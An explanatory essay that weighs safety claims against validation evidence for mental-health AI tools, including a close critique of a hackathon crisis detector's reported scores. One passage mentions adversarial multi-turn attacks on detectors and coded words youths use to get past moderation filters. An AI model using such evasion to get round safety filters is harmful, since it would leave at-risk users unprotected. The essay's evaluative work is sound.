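# Safety claims and validation evidence in prototype AI safety tools

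## What are prototype AI safety tools, and what do they claim?

An AI safety tool is software that its makers advertise as making an AI system, or the people using it, safer. Companies, university groups, charities and hackathon teams build such tools, and many are prototypes that work in a demonstration or an early release but have no established record in real use. That is acceptable, since nobody should expect a student team with a week to spend to run a clinical trial. It becomes a problem when builders claim more for a tool than their tests support.

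Validation evidence consists of test results that bear on whether a tool does what its makers claim, for the people and setting named in the claim. For example, a filter that performs well on messages from English-speaking adults has no validation evidence for French-speaking teenagers until someone tests it on their messages.

### Four kinds of tool

Crisis detectors analyze what a person writes and estimate whether that person, or someone else, is in danger. *MindGuard* (Farinhas, Guerreiro and colleagues, 2026) describes one from the digital health company Sword Health. The detector classifies each message a user sends to a mental health chatbot as safe, a risk of self-harm, or a risk of harm to others. It also uses the earlier conversation, since wording alone can mislead. For example, "I'm drowning in work" is a figure of speech and should be classified as safe, unlike "I want to end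 it." After an alarm, the chatbot's operator can show crisis resources, change the tone of the reply, or bring in a human.

Guardrails are separate filters that check what users write or what a model answers, and flag or block whatever they classify as dangerous. A crisis detector built into a chatbot is an input guardrail. ROOST's *Mila’s Suicide Prevention Guardrail* announces an output guardrail, a small open-source model from the Quebec AI institute Mila that checks a chatbot's replies for encouragement of suicide or instructions for it. Developers can run it on an ordinary processor and use it alongside other filters.

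Therapy chatbots, which talk with users directly, count as safety tools when their makers sell them as a clinically safe place for a distressed person to turn. *Toward a Living Meta-Framework for Evaluating Generative AI in Mental Health* gives Woebot, Wysa and Youper as examples and traces a shift in how such products work. Woebot, which many regard as the first therapy chatbot, appears to have relied on scripts until its app closed in 2025, while Wysa began with rules and has since added generative AI. A scripted chatbot can send only prewritten sentences, while a generative one composes new sentences for every user, so a study of the scripted version offers limited assurance about its generative successor.

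AI-text detectors estimate whether a person or a language model wrote a passage. A lecturer pastes in an essay and gets a score. Schools buy these detectors to protect against misuse of AI, but a false alarm puts a student who wrote the essay honestly under suspicion.

### Five types of claim

Makers of all four kinds of tool draw on a fairly small stock of claims.

| Type of claim | Typical wording | What would have to be true |
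|---|---|---|
| Performance | "95% accurate" | Someone measured the figure on enough cases, similar to those the tool will meet, that played no part in building it |
| Clinical | "evidence-based", "clinically designed" | Studies with patients or users show that this tool detects or improves what its makers claim; for "designed", clinicians shaped the decisions that matter |
| Compliance | "HIPAA compliant" | The seller handles health data as that US privacy law requires |
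| Readiness | "deployment-ready" | The tool works in the buyer's setting, with people and procedures in place to act on its alarms and deal with its failures |
| Borrowed authority | "FDA designation" | The US Food and Drug Administration examined this product, for this use, and decided what the buyer takes it to have decided |

Claims of compliance and borrowed authority are the easiest to read too much into, because a true statement about data handling or regulatory status may have no bearing on whether the tool works. Clinical and readiness claims can be ambiguous, because the same phrase can describe how a team built the tool or what happens when people use it.

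*Guardrail Design for the Kids Help Phone Virtual Assistant* is one team's report from a hackathon on chatbot safety for a Canadian youth crisis line. The seven-day event drew 80 teams, according to Mila's *Building Safer AI for Youth Mental Health*. The team called its crisis detector "clinically designed" because it errs toward false alarms rather than missed crises, and "deployment-ready" because it responds in under 200 milliseconds, runs from end to end and needs no outside service. These are sensible engineering properties. Hackathon judges probably took "deployment-ready" to mean that the code runs, but a helpline manager might think it means the detector can be put into service. The manager would also need to know how many alarms counsellors would face each shift and what happens to a teenager whom the detector misses.

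Sword Health's work on MindGuard had more clinical input. Ten licensed psychologists played patients in conversations with a chatbot, and three others labelled the messages for risk. This supports a claim that clinicians shaped the tool and its test, but the evidence doesn't come from patients, and people in distress may write quite differently from psychologists acting it out.

### A proven method and an unproven product

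Many clinical claims rely on research about something other than the product, usually cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT). CBT is a structured talking treatment in which patients learn to notice and test unhelpful thoughts and to change the habits that keep a problem going. In *Using science to sell apps*, Larsen, Huckvale and colleagues (2019) reviewed the store descriptions of leading mental health apps. CBT for depression or anxiety was the most common combination of technique and condition, and their literature search found positive evidence for that combination.

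A chatbot's web page might cite trials of CBT and call the chatbot evidence-based. The trial results carry over only if the chatbot actually delivers CBT, rather than friendly conversation that uses CBT terms. Users must also stay long enough to do the exercises, and must resemble the patients in the trials, who may have had a therapist checking on them. And the chatbot must not introduce a harm of its own, such as continuing with a worksheet after a user mentions suicide. The trials can't show whether these conditions are met, because they didn't test the chatbot. Larsen and colleagues warn that apps offering CBT may follow very little of it, and that finding out would require looking inside the app.

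Basing a chatbot on a treatment that works is better than inventing a new treatment, and makes the product more likely to help. In Larsen and colleagues' terms, such an app may be evidence-informed without being evidence-based. A prototype can claim from the start that it "uses exercises drawn from CBT". The claim "clinically proven" requires a study of the chatbot itself, and that study may no longer support the claim after a major change to the software.

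### What "95% accurate" can hide

Performance claims look the most solid of the five because they come with numbers. In a hypothetical example, a detector is run on 1,000 messages, 40 of which come from people in crisis.

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crisis messages | 36 | 4 | 40 |
| Harmless messages | 48 | 912 | 960 |
| Total | 84 | 916 | 1,000 |

- Recall, also called sensitivity, is the share of true cases that the detector catches: 36 of 40, or 0.90.
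- Specificity is the share of harmless cases that it correctly leaves alone: 912 of 960, or 0.95.
- Precision is the share of its alarms that are true cases: 36 of 84, or 0.43.
- The F1 score is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), and runs from 0 to 1. Here it is 0.58.

The detector's accuracy, the share of all messages it gets right, is 948 in 1,000, which a seller could truthfully round to 95%. But a program that never raised an alarm would score 96% while missing every person in crisis. Real test sets also consist mostly of safe messages. In the one that Farinhas and colleagues released, 96.3% of 1,134 user messages are safe, which leaves about 42 unsafe ones. Each additional miss therefore lowers recall by more than two percentage points.

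Recall can also mislead when reported alone. Most detectors produce a score and raise an alarm when it exceeds a threshold the builder picks. Lowering the threshold catches more crises but disturbs more people who are fine. At the extreme, an early classifier in the hackathon team's report marked every conversation as high-risk, which gave it a recall of 1.00 and an F1 score of 0.62. F1 only partly penalises such false alarms. It also weights precision and recall equally, which few clinicians would do when one error is an unnecessary check-in and the other is a missed suicide risk.

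The mix of cases in the test set matters just as much. If half the test messages were crises and half were harmless, the invented detector's precision would rise from 0.43 to 0.95 and its F1 from 0.58 to 0.92, with recall and specificity unchanged. ABC7 Bay Area's *Over 1 million people talk to ChatGPT about suicide weekly* (2025) reports OpenAI's October 2025 estimate that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning. If the detector screened users at that rate, with the same recall and specificity, only about one alarm in 38 would be true. A performance claim therefore means little unless the reader knows how common true cases were in the test and how common they are where the tool will run.

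### Three rungs of evidence, and attacks from the side

Hua, Siddals, Ma and colleagues reviewed 160 studies of mental health chatbots and arranged the possible tests in three tiers.

The lowest level of evidence is the bench test, which uses prepared examples and no real users. In bench tests, Mila's guardrail reached an F1 of 0.99 on 1,200 synthetic examples, which a model or staff wrote for the purpose, and a recall of around 0.89 on a smaller handmade set of indirect and coded cases. ROOST called the release a beta and listed performance on real chatbot output as work still to do, a description that roughly fits results of this kind. A bench test can be much more elaborate than a fixed list of examples and still involve no patients. In *VERA-MH Concept Paper* (Belli, Bentley and colleagues, 2025), one language model plays a person seeking help, the chatbot under test responds over many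 turns, and a second model scores the conversation against a rubric that clinicians wrote.

The next stage is a pilot, in which researchers observe whether real people can and will use the tool for a while. In a typical example, *User Experience and Early Clinical Outcomes of a Mental Wellness Chatbot*, three successive groups of adults with at least mild anxiety or depression used a prototype for two weeks, rated it, and completed symptom measures before and after. The study had no comparison group or random assignment, so it describes any improvement as exploratory. People tend to sign up for help when they feel unusually bad, and some would have felt better two weeks later anyway. A pilot can show that people find a tool usable and acceptable. *Mapping Technologies, Support Functions, Evaluation Outcomes, and Safety Governance*, a review of chatbots that support cancer patients, treats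 this as an appropriate early goal and distinguishes it from lasting benefit and safety.

At the top tier, researchers test for clinical effect, ideally by randomly assigning people to the tool or an alternative and comparing their outcomes. Hua and colleagues found that only 16% of studies of chatbots built on large language models had done such testing. Their top tier concerns symptom relief, which suits a therapy chatbot. A crisis detector does not treat anyone, so the equivalent question is whether it identifies which real users are in danger and whether those users then get help sooner.

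Adversarial testing, in which people or programs actively try to make a tool fail, falls outside this ladder because the three rungs mostly concern ordinary use. A chatbot that helped the average participant in a trial may still fail when someone spends an hour coaxing it. Farinhas and colleagues ran automated attacks over multi-turn conversations and measured how often they succeeded. People can also evade safeguards without malicious intent. The hackathon team points out that young people write "unalive" or "sewer slide" to get past moderation filters, so a youth helpline encounters evasive language from the users it most wants to identify.

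### Why the cases come from mental health

Overstated claims could occur wherever people sell safety software, but most documented ones concern mental health, partly because so many people use AI for it. *AI use surging for mental health help among young people* (Powell, 2026) describes a survey of 1,727 people led by Hao Yu. It found that almost one in five Americans aged 12 to 21 used AI for mental health advice, up from one in eight a year earlier, and that most of them had told no adult. Yu links the rise to a shortage of clinicians. He also says that AI companies promised guardrails and that there is little empirical evidence on how they are keeping those promises.

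The possible harm is also serious enough to have led to lawsuits and news coverage. CBS News' *She confided in ChatGPT the night of her suicide* covers a mother's lawsuit alleging that the chatbot's design led to her daughter's death. In October 2026 eight US state attorneys general sued OpenAI, and Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, report that the main charge is making unfounded claims of safety. These are allegations about a very large company's general-purpose product, not a prototype, but the states' suit also concerns a safety claim and the evidence behind it.

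Finally, mental health already had researchers who were used to checking claims. When apps arrived, psychiatrists and psychologists had trials, symptom scales and a habit of asking for evidence, and they applied these to apps well before chatbots became popular. Larsen and colleagues checked each claim in 73 app descriptions and searched the literature for every technique the sellers named. Other kinds of safety tool may have had less of this scrutiny, so the concentration of cases in mental health partly reflects where people have looked. It is weak evidence that builders of mental health tools exaggerate more than others.

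## How often do claims go beyond the evidence?

A direct answer would require collecting the claims that makers of many safety tools make, looking for evidence behind each claim, and reporting the share that go beyond it. The closest surveys do parts of this for related groups: mental health apps, digital health companies and published studies of therapy chatbots. They suggest that sellers of health software often promise a benefit without offering evidence from the product itself, and that few studies of the newest chatbots test whether users get better. The percentages in these surveys measure quite different things, and none is a rate of false advertising.

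### Effectiveness claims in the app stores

The survey by Larsen and colleagues dates from 2019, so it describes the market before chatbots built on large language models. The team searched Google's and Apple's app stores for apps on depression, anxiety, self-harm, substance use and schizophrenia, and got 1,435 results. They screened up to 40 top-ranked apps from each search, removed duplicates and apps for professionals, and coded the store descriptions of the remaining 73.

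| What the store description contained | Apps, out of 73 |
|---|---|
| A claim of effectiveness | 47 (64%) |
| Scientific language in support | 32 (44%) |
| A named scientific technique | 24 (33%) |
| A medical or legal disclaimer | 22 (30%) |
| Evidence from the app itself | 2 (2.7%) |
| A citation to published research | 1 (1.4%) |

Of the two apps with direct evidence, one had a pilot study showing reduced anxiety and depression, and the other had data showing that users regularly reported feeling better afterwards. So at least 45 of the 47 sellers who claimed effectiveness described no result from their own app.

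The 45 claims are not necessarily false. Larsen and colleagues read only the descriptions, so they would have counted a seller with a published trial as offering no support if the description didn't mention it. That omission seems unlikely, but it is possible. The category was also broad. The most common effectiveness claim was that the app improved knowledge or skills for managing one's own condition, which is much more modest than a claim to relieve depression. Only seven sellers claimed to detect or diagnose a condition, the claim closest to that of a crisis detector. Five of the seven supported it with scientific language, and none offered any other kind of support.

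The team then searched the literature for evidence behind the techniques that sellers named. The 24 apps with a named technique gave 49 pairings of a technique with a condition, and the team found positive evidence for 26 pairings, unclear evidence for 13 and none for 10. Binaural beats, an audio technique that plays a slightly different tone in each ear, came up repeatedly for depression and anxiety, but the team found no evidence for either use. Eight of the 24 apps relied on at least one technique without any support in the literature. Sellers described another eight apps only with general phrases such as "evidence-based treatment", without naming a technique.

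Lower-ranked apps may not be worse than these top-ranked ones. *Systematic assessment of the quality and integrity* (2022) covers 92 of the most visible apps for depression, anxiety and mood, and reports no significant correlation between an app's visibility and its quality score. Only one of the 92 apps met all five steps of the assessment, but this doesn't mean the other 91 lacked evidence, because the raters checked evidence only for the nine apps that reached that step. Seven of those nine passed it. Half of the 92 apps had already failed the first step, which required an app to be available in both major stores and updated in the previous 180 days.

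Morley, Laitila and colleagues (2025) came closer to a direct measurement in *An App a Day will (Probably Not) Keep the Doctor Away*, which audited 220 health apps on Apple's App Store for public evidence behind their effectiveness claims. They limited each search to 15 minutes on Google and Google Scholar because they wanted to know what an ordinary person considering the app could find. The sellers of 44% of the apps said they had evidence, but more than 70% of that group relied publicly on evidence of low or very low quality. These figures imply that for at most 29 apps, or 13% of the sample, the sellers said they had evidence and could publicly point to something better.

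The audit covers health apps of all kinds, and the team chose search terms to match what consumers look for and what health policy prioritises. Its percentages therefore do not represent the whole market of more than 350,000 health apps. The audit also does not count evidence that a company keeps private or that takes an hour to find. It is still relevant to safety tools because Morley and colleagues found that sellers of mental health and diagnostic apps were especially prone to borrow evidence from other settings, typically offline ones, or to rely on unpublished figures about their users.

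The difference between two apps in 73 in 2019 and 44% in 2025 doesn't show that sellers improved a great deal, because the two studies counted different things. Larsen's team counted results from the app itself that appeared in the store description, while Morley's team counted any statement that evidence existed, including evidence from elsewhere.

### More claims do not go with more trials

In *Assessing the Clinical Robustness of Digital Health Startups*, Day, Shah and colleagues (2022) compared the claims of 224 US companies with their clinical trials and regulatory filings. The companies sold products to prevent, diagnose or treat disease. Each company's "clinical robustness" score was the total number of its trials on the public register ClinicalTrials.gov and its filings of three types with the US Food and Drug Administration. In the summer of 2021, the team also read every page of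 each company's website and counted the numerical claims about outcomes, such as a percentage reduction in symptoms.

Ninety-eight companies (44%) scored zero, the median score was 1, and 45 companies scored 5 or more. Companies made an average of 1.3 claims each, of which 0.5 were clinical and the rest concerned costs or user engagement, and 43% of companies made none.

The number of clinical claims a company made was almost unrelated to its evidence score. The r² was 0.02, meaning that differences in the score account for about 2% of the variation in the number of claims. Rock Health's *Assessing the clinical robustness of digital health startups*, a summary from the venture fund that supplied the data, offers two explanations: some companies make claims without robust evidence, and others undersell the robust evidence they have.

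A weak correlation is not itself a sign of exaggeration, because the correlation could be close to zero even if every claim in the sample were true and well supported. One good trial can fully support a claim, and a company that runs more trials doesn't need to add more claims to its website.

Of the 224 companies, 32 (14%) made at least one numerical claim about their product's clinical benefit but had a score of zero, meaning they had neither a registered trial nor a regulatory filing. Their share of the companies that made clinical claims is more informative. Day and colleagues don't report that share, but their medians imply that it is at least about 29%. The median number of clinical claims was zero, so at least 113 companies made none and at most 111 made one or more, and 32 is 29% of 111. Most companies with a score of zero were more restrained, since 66 of the 98 made no numerical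 clinical claim.

The 29% could be off in either direction. It may be too high because the score excludes journal articles, so a company with a published but unregistered study would appear to have no evidence. Rock Health says it left articles out because they often concern a general method, such as therapy by video, rather than the company's own version of it. The figure may be too low because a trial earns the same point whether or not it showed that the product worked, and the team did not check whether a company's trials were relevant to its claims. The words "clinically proven" would also not have counted as a claim without a figure attached, which leaves out much of the vaguest marketing, where the worst exaggeration probably is.

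The sample also leaves out the smallest and largest developers. Companies needed at least one funding round of $2 million or more to qualify, which excludes student teams and most very young startups, and the database did not cover large technology conglomerates. The remaining companies were 7.7 years old on average and had raised $8.2 billion in total, or about $37 million each. Most of them could presumably have paid for a trial. A hackathon team could not, so the same score of zero is much weaker evidence about the team's conduct.

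### 16% of studies is not 16% of products

In the review by Hua and colleagues, 16% of the studies of language-model chatbots tested clinical efficacy, and another 77% were in early validation. Across all 160 studies, which date from 2020 to 2024 and include older types of chatbot, 47% tested efficacy. That total includes the language-model studies, so the share among older types must have been higher than 47%.

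Part of that gap exists because the technology is new. Language-model chatbots made up 45% of new studies in 2024, after several years in which rule-based systems dominated. A trial has to recruit patients, follow them for weeks or months and get through publication, so a new technology will have many bench tests and few trials even if all its builders intend to run one. The share of trials should rise as the field matures. If it hasn't risen in a few years, newness will no longer be a good explanation for the gap.

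Hua and colleagues also counted tests rather than claims, so the 16% excludes even studies that ran a bench test and accurately reported it as one. By that count, few studies of language-model chatbots could support a claim of clinical benefit. The reviewers did find one kind of overclaim, about the software rather than its effects: many products marketed as "AI-powered" ran on simple scripts.

Hua's review gives 16% as a share of studies, but the figure's meaning easily changes when other people repeat it. *AI Safety Training Can be Clinically Harmful* (Suhas, Sherrill and colleagues, 2026) cites the review and states that "only 16% of LLM-based chatbot interventions have undergone rigorous clinical efficacy testing". Because an intervention is a particular treatment or program, readers will naturally take this to mean that 16% of chatbots have had a proper trial. Suppose that researchers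 have published 25 studies, each of a different chatbot, that four of these test efficacy, and that app stores offer another 75 chatbots that nobody has studied. Then 16% of the studies test efficacy, but only 4% of the chatbots have been tested for it.

| | Trials concentrated on one chatbot | Trials spread across chatbots |
|---|---|---|
| Efficacy studies | 4 of 25 (16%) | 4 of 25 (16%) |
| How the studies fall | One chatbot has all 4 efficacy studies; 21 others have one early study each | Four chatbots each have 1 efficacy study and 4 early ones; a fifth has 5 early ones |
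| Studied chatbots with an efficacy test | 1 of 22 (5%) | 4 of 5 (80%) |
| All chatbots with an efficacy test | 1 of 97 (1%) | 4 of 80 (5%) |

SmarterArticles' *The Unproven Cure* (2026), a blog essay that traced the figure back to its source, argues that the true share among the chatbots people use is almost certainly below 16%, because commercial apps and general-purpose assistants with no published study are not counted. That is probably right, and the bottom row of the table shows why, but the true share can't be calculated from Hua's review. Conversely, some of the chatbots that have been through a trial are not products. SmarterArticles points out that Therabot, a Dartmouth College chatbot that went through a randomised trial, is a research prototype that the public cannot download.

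*AI Safety Training Can be Clinically Harmful* cites two different 16% figures in consecutive sentences. The second comes from a different review, in which Gaus and colleagues examined 132 studies. They found that researchers screened the chatbot's output for harmful or counter-therapeutic content in 16% of the client-facing studies. Only 18% of the client-facing studies had a safety protocol for detecting acute risk such as self-harm.

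### What researchers measure when they don't run a trial

Two smaller reviews show more clearly what the early studies contain. *Large Language Model–Based Chatbots and Agentic AI for Mental Health Counseling* (Cho, Wang and colleagues, 2026) covers 20 studies selected from 1,593 search results. None of the 20 reported a preregistered randomised trial or independent clinical validation in real-world care.

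Most of the studies measured the quality of the text. Eleven of the 20 used scores such as BLEU, which compares a chatbot's reply with a reference reply and rewards overlapping words. Such scores are a poor measure of safety, since a reply that drops the word "not" from "you should not be alone tonight" would still overlap almost completely with the original. Eighteen studies included human judgements, often of empathy, fluency or relevance. The panels were sometimes small, with six experts or evaluators in four studies. Only three studies used established psychological measures, and only three mentioned possible harms, all briefly. Cho and colleagues found no study that had systematically audited its chatbot for safety with high-risk users.

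These are reasonable ways to develop a chatbot, and a builder can fairly report that six evaluators found the replies empathetic. But that result doesn't justify calling the chatbot "clinically validated" on a website, because nobody in such a study has measured whether patients improved.

None of the 20 studies was a registered randomised trial, but concluding that no such trial existed would also go beyond the evidence. *NEJM AI* published the Therabot trial, with 210 participants, in March 2025, according to SmarterArticles. Cho's team ran its search that May, but Therabot is not among the 20 studies. Reviewers' search terms and inclusion criteria determine which studies they count, and in a field with so few trials, missing one can lead them to report none when there are a few.

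In *Human-centred AI therapy*, Olisaeloka, Richardson and colleagues narrowed 1,899 records to 21 studies in 11 countries, most of which examined early-stage chatbots based on cognitive behavioural therapy. Users reported moderate to high satisfaction, but they commonly used the chatbots less over time. *Generative AI Mental Health Chatbots*, which reports the same counts, attributes this decline to limited interactivity and to a loss of trust after inaccurate or ill-fitting replies. High satisfaction scores may therefore come partly from the period before users lost interest.

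There is even less evidence on harm. *Safety Mechanisms and Risk Mitigation in Generative AI Mental Health Chatbots*, also based on 21 studies in 11 countries, reports that most crisis referral protocols were underdeveloped and that systematic monitoring of adverse events (harms that occur during a study) was sparse. The documented failures included missed suicidal thoughts, but with so little monitoring, nobody can calculate how often such failures occur. A builder may also truthfully write "no adverse events reported" about a study in which nobody recorded them.

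Cho's review of 20 studies and Olisaeloka's of 21 probably overlap, so they can't be counted as 41 separate pieces of evidence. Both teams searched much the same literature, Cho's in May 2025 and Olisaeloka's in July, and neither review covers trials published since. Both reviews include only chatbots built specifically for mental health, which leaves out the general assistants that many distressed people use.

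### What this suggests about hackathon and open-source tools

None of these surveys covers claims made by hackathon teams or open-source safety projects. Larsen's and Morley's teams sampled app stores, Day's sampled venture-funded companies, and the chatbot reviewers sampled published studies. Nearly all of these surveys would miss a student team's crisis detector with a page of documentation and a demonstration video, as well as most guardrails and AI-text detectors, which are neither health apps nor therapy chatbots.

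In the company figures, 44% of businesses with millions in funding and several years of operation had no registered trial or filing, so a team that has existed for a week will almost never have one. If none of the tools in a group has clinical evidence, every claim of proven clinical benefit goes beyond the evidence, and the rate of clinical overclaiming is the share of teams that make such a claim.

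App stores are a poor guide to that choice. App sellers write for customers who mostly can't check their claims, and they have a direct financial reason to sound scientific. Open-source maintainers write largely for developers, who can run the code and complain publicly when it falls short. Some maintainers label early releases plainly, as ROOST did when it called Mila's guardrail a beta. Hackathon teams are harder to predict. They write quickly for judges in a contest where a confident pitch helps, usually without a lawyer or clinician reading the final text, but they have less to sell, and the judges know how little time they had.

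The type of claim probably differs too. A team with a week to build a tool is more likely to quote a recall or F1 score from a bench test than to promise relief from depression. Whether such a score is fair depends on the test examples, which these surveys did not examine. Recording what each team claimed in the 80 entries to the Kids Help Phone event would reveal more about hackathon tools than any percentage from the app stores.

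## What evidence stands behind a hackathon or student prototype?

The evidence behind a hackathon prototype is usually a bench test that its builders designed and ran in a few days. The claims such a test can support depend on details that seldom fit on a summary page, such as who labelled the examples and which version of the software produced the score. One team at the Kids Help Phone hackathon published enough of this detail for readers to check its main claims.

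### A week of work with synthetic data

The event ran from March 16 to 23, 2026. Mila organised it with the telecom company Bell, the computing company Buzz HPC and Kids Help Phone, and counted 333 participants in the 80 teams. Kids Help Phone is developing a chatbot, and Mila said the teams' tools would inform it. In the launch announcement, Mila (2026) cited the helpline's figure of more than 3.7 million uses of its services in 2025, so a flaw carried over into the chatbot could affect many young people.

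The rules limited what evidence a team could have. Mila's event page, *Championing AI for good*, required participants to use only synthetic data and no real personal information. This protected people who contact a helpline, but it also ruled out testing on their messages, so even a careful team could not have produced clinical validation that week.

Clinical advice was easier to get, though not certain. Mila promised on its page to hold a team-matching session to give every group both technical and clinical expertise, but Bell told applicants that specific team compositions were not guaranteed. The judging panel included clinical psychologists and specialists in AI safety and user experience.

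### Two scores in one report

The team built a detector that reads a young person's conversation with the helpline's virtual assistant and flags it if the person seems at high risk. The headline result on the summary page of the team's report is an F1 of 0.885, with a recall of 0.892 and a precision of 0.879. Five pages later, the team reports an F1 of 0.720 and a recall of 0.857 for a version tested on the "seed validation set", which the organisers provided.

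The team published ratios for these results rather than counts, but a reader can work out possible counts from them. The smallest whole numbers that fit the headline ratios are 58 crises caught out of 65, with 8 false alarms, which give a recall of 0.892 (58 ÷ 65) and a precision of 0.879 (58 ÷ 66). On the seed set, the results table gives a precision of 0.621. Catching 36 of 42 crises, with 22 false alarms, would fit both that precision (36 ÷ 58) and the seed-set recall of 0.857 (36 ÷ 42).

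An early version of the detector flagged every conversation, so its precision of 0.447 must equal the share of crises in the seed set. The team mentions 42 high-risk cases, which implies a set of 94 conversations (42 ÷ 94 = 0.447), 52 of them harmless. Lompo (2026) describes a guardrail for what looks like the same task and reports a test on 94 conversations, 42 of them high-risk, but doesn't name the hackathon. The team's other counts are therefore still inferences from rounded figures.

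| Detector and test set | High-risk conversations caught | Harmless conversations flagged | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team's headline result, test set not named | 58 of 65 | 8 | 0.885 |
| Team's version with a language-model check, seed set | 36 of 42 | 22 of 52 | 0.720 |
| Team's early version that flagged everything, seed set | 42 of 42 | 52 of 52 | 0.618 |
| Lompo's detector, apparently the same seed set | 37 of 42 | 8 of 52 | 0.851 |

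The difference between the two recall figures could easily be chance. With only 42 crises in the test, the 95% interval around 0.857 runs from roughly 0.72 to 0.93. The interval around the headline recall runs from about 0.79 to 0.95.

False alarms are the bigger problem. The version tested on the seed set flagged 22 of the 52 harmless conversations, or 42%, and even allowing for the small sample, the plausible range is about 30% to 56%. Lompo's detector caught one more crisis and raised 14 fewer false alarms. The reduction in false alarms matters far more to a helpline manager than the one extra crisis, especially because crises would probably make up a smaller share of real conversations than of this test set.

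The text of the team's report doesn't identify the dataset used for the headline score. The team may have calculated the score on conversations it generated itself, or taken it from the contest's official leaderboard, which the team mentions. A leaderboard score would be better evidence, because the organisers would have chosen the examples.

### What "9.4 times more crises caught" compares

The team also says on the summary page that the detector catches 9.4 times more crises than the baseline. They got this figure by dividing the headline recall of 0.892 by a baseline recall of 0.095. But the baseline ran on the seed set, where 0.095 corresponds to 4 of 42 crises, while the headline recall is based on 65 crises and so comes from a different set.

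In a like-for-like comparison on the seed set, the prototype caught 36 crises and the baseline caught 4, a ratio of 9, so the mistake barely changes the result. A more serious problem is that this ratio is a poor measure of progress, because an early version that flagged every conversation caught 42 crises, or 10.5 times as many as the baseline.

The baseline is also easy to misread. The summary page lists it under the problems of the Kids Help Phone assistant and comments that it misses more than nine in ten crises. The body of the report explains that the figures come from the "standard hackathon example classifier", presumably starter code for participants, so they don't show that the helpline misses nine in ten crises. The baseline figures are also inconsistent, since a precision of 0.286 and a recall of 0.095 give an F1 of 0.143, not the reported 0.167. This error makes the team's improvement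 look smaller than it would against the correct baseline.

### Which version is ready to deploy?

The "deployment-ready" claim is based on the speed and independence of an ensemble of small classifiers, which the team trained to sort conversations into high and low risk. The ensemble answers in under 200 milliseconds because it doesn't use a large language model.

The slower version, which has the published F1 of 0.720 on the seed set, sends borderline conversations to Command A, a large language model from Cohere, and takes 479 milliseconds on average. The summary page therefore combines the fast version's engineering advantages with a case for deployment that the slower version's results aren't enough to support.

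The only seed-set result on the summary page is that the system caught 42 of 42 high-risk cases. The page gives no false-alarm count, and the result can't apply to the version that caught 36.

In its conclusion, the team reports that its trained classifiers were badly calibrated, so their scores did not work as probabilities of risk. Small changes to the alarm threshold had no effect, and at thresholds above 0.50 the classifiers raised no alarms. The team calls this a "fundamental disqualifier" in clinical settings and recommends adding a language model. Yet the fast system on the summary page is made of trained classifiers, which makes the choice of version even harder. The later ensemble may have fixed the problem, but a buyer would need to see evidence of that before connecting it to a helpline.

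None of this suggests an intention to mislead. The report gives the lower score on page seven, and the inconsistencies look like the result of several people merging drafts near a deadline. But someone who read only the summary page would think that one system is fast, independent of outside services and accurate on the organisers' examples, and the report doesn't establish that such a system exists.

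### When a language model writes the answer key

To get labelled conversations for training its detector, the team had the language model Mistral Large 3 play young people talking with the helpline's live virtual assistant. In a week, the team collected 10,199 conversations in English, Quebec French and a mixture of the two.

A language model also decided which of these conversations were high-risk. The team gave it twelve warning signs, such as talk of being a burden or saying farewell. They ran the model up to five times per conversation, with different amounts of randomness, and stopped once three answers agreed. Any conversation that contained one of about 40 crisis phrases counted as high-risk regardless of the vote.

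Voting removes some of the random variation in a model's answers, but not a mistake that the model makes every time. Five clinicians might disagree because they trained in different places and have seen different patients, which would show that a case is difficult. Five runs of one model with the same instructions share the same systematic errors, so a unanimous vote may only mean that the model is consistently wrong.

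The phrase list also causes errors when people exaggerate or joke. One of its entries is "kms", short for "kill myself". A teenager who writes "kms this homework is so long" is probably exaggerating, but the team's rule labels the conversation a crisis. The team criticises the helpline's assistant for failing to recognise dark humour, and gives "dying of boredom" as an example of a harmless phrase that detectors must learn not to flag. Yet the override teaches the detector to treat some jokes as emergencies. The detector also has its own list of phrases that automatically trigger an alarm. If the two lists overlap, the detector would get credit for applying the same rule that helped set the labels it is tested against.

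These errors may not show up in a test score. Suppose the 65 crises behind the headline result came from the team's generated conversations, and the language model had wrongly labelled another ten crises as low-risk. A detector trained on that model's labels would probably miss the same ten, and those misses would be scored as correct. Measured recall would still be 58 of 65, or 0.89, while true recall would be 58 of 75, or 0.77. Only someone who labelled the conversations independently could find the difference.

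Clinicians' labels aren't perfect either, but they show whether a trained person would have wanted to step in, which is what a helpline cares about. The model's labels show only whether the detector agrees with the model. "Clinically designed" suggests that the detector was checked against clinicians' judgment, but the team mentions no clinician who reviewed its labels or chose its alarm threshold. The team's preference for false alarms over missed crises is clinically reasonable, but 22 false alarms in 52 may be more than a clinical service would accept.

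The seed set may have label problems of its own. Lompo looked at the five high-risk conversations his detector missed and judged all of them borderline. In one, someone is stressed about starting at a new school, and Lompo is probably right that few people would call that a crisis. He concludes that true recall may be higher than 0.881.

The five misses may be borderline cases, but reviewing them alone can only raise the score. If all five were relabeled as harmless, recall would rise to 37 of 37. Some of the 37 successes might be equally borderline, and some of the eight false alarms might be real crises. A fair review would cover all 94 conversations, and the reviewers wouldn't know what the detector had decided.

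### Where the team's evidence is good

*Liminal* (2026), an account by a student team member working as an AI developer for the first time, reports that the team's first model scored 1.000 on both precision and recall after training on data the organisers provided. The team recognised this as overfitting, which happens when a model learns its training examples so closely that it performs poorly on new ones. It generated more varied conversations instead of advertising the perfect score.

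The new data may not have fully fixed the problem. The team limited each simulated message to 15 words to imitate how teenagers text, but one conversation Lompo quotes from his test set opens with a sentence of more than 20 words. If that test set is the organisers' seed set, the detector was trained on messages systematically shorter than some of those it was tested on. Differences like this could explain part of the gap between the team's two F1 scores, although the scores also come from different versions.

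The team has stronger evidence for its findings about the virtual assistant than for its claims about the detector. It found at least 1,128 failures across the simulated conversations. In about 64% of these failures, the assistant answered in English when the young person had written in French or a mixture of languages. Another 25% involved phrases such as wanting everything "to stop permanently", which the assistant treated as ordinary sadness. In around 1%, the young person described abuse and the assistant directed them to an adult at home, who might be the abuser.

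A claim that a chatbot can fail in a particular way needs much less evidence than a claim that a detector works. One genuine transcript of the assistant giving that advice about abuse is enough to show that it can happen, even though a language model played the child. The percentages are weaker evidence because they depend on the scenarios the team chose to simulate. Kids Help Phone could act on the transcripts without accepting any of the detector's scores.

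### A beta that states its limits

Four months after the hackathon, Mila released its own guardrail with ROOST, the nonprofit that publishes open-source safety tools. The guardrail's builders had more time and access to clinicians, but the published evidence again consists of bench tests.

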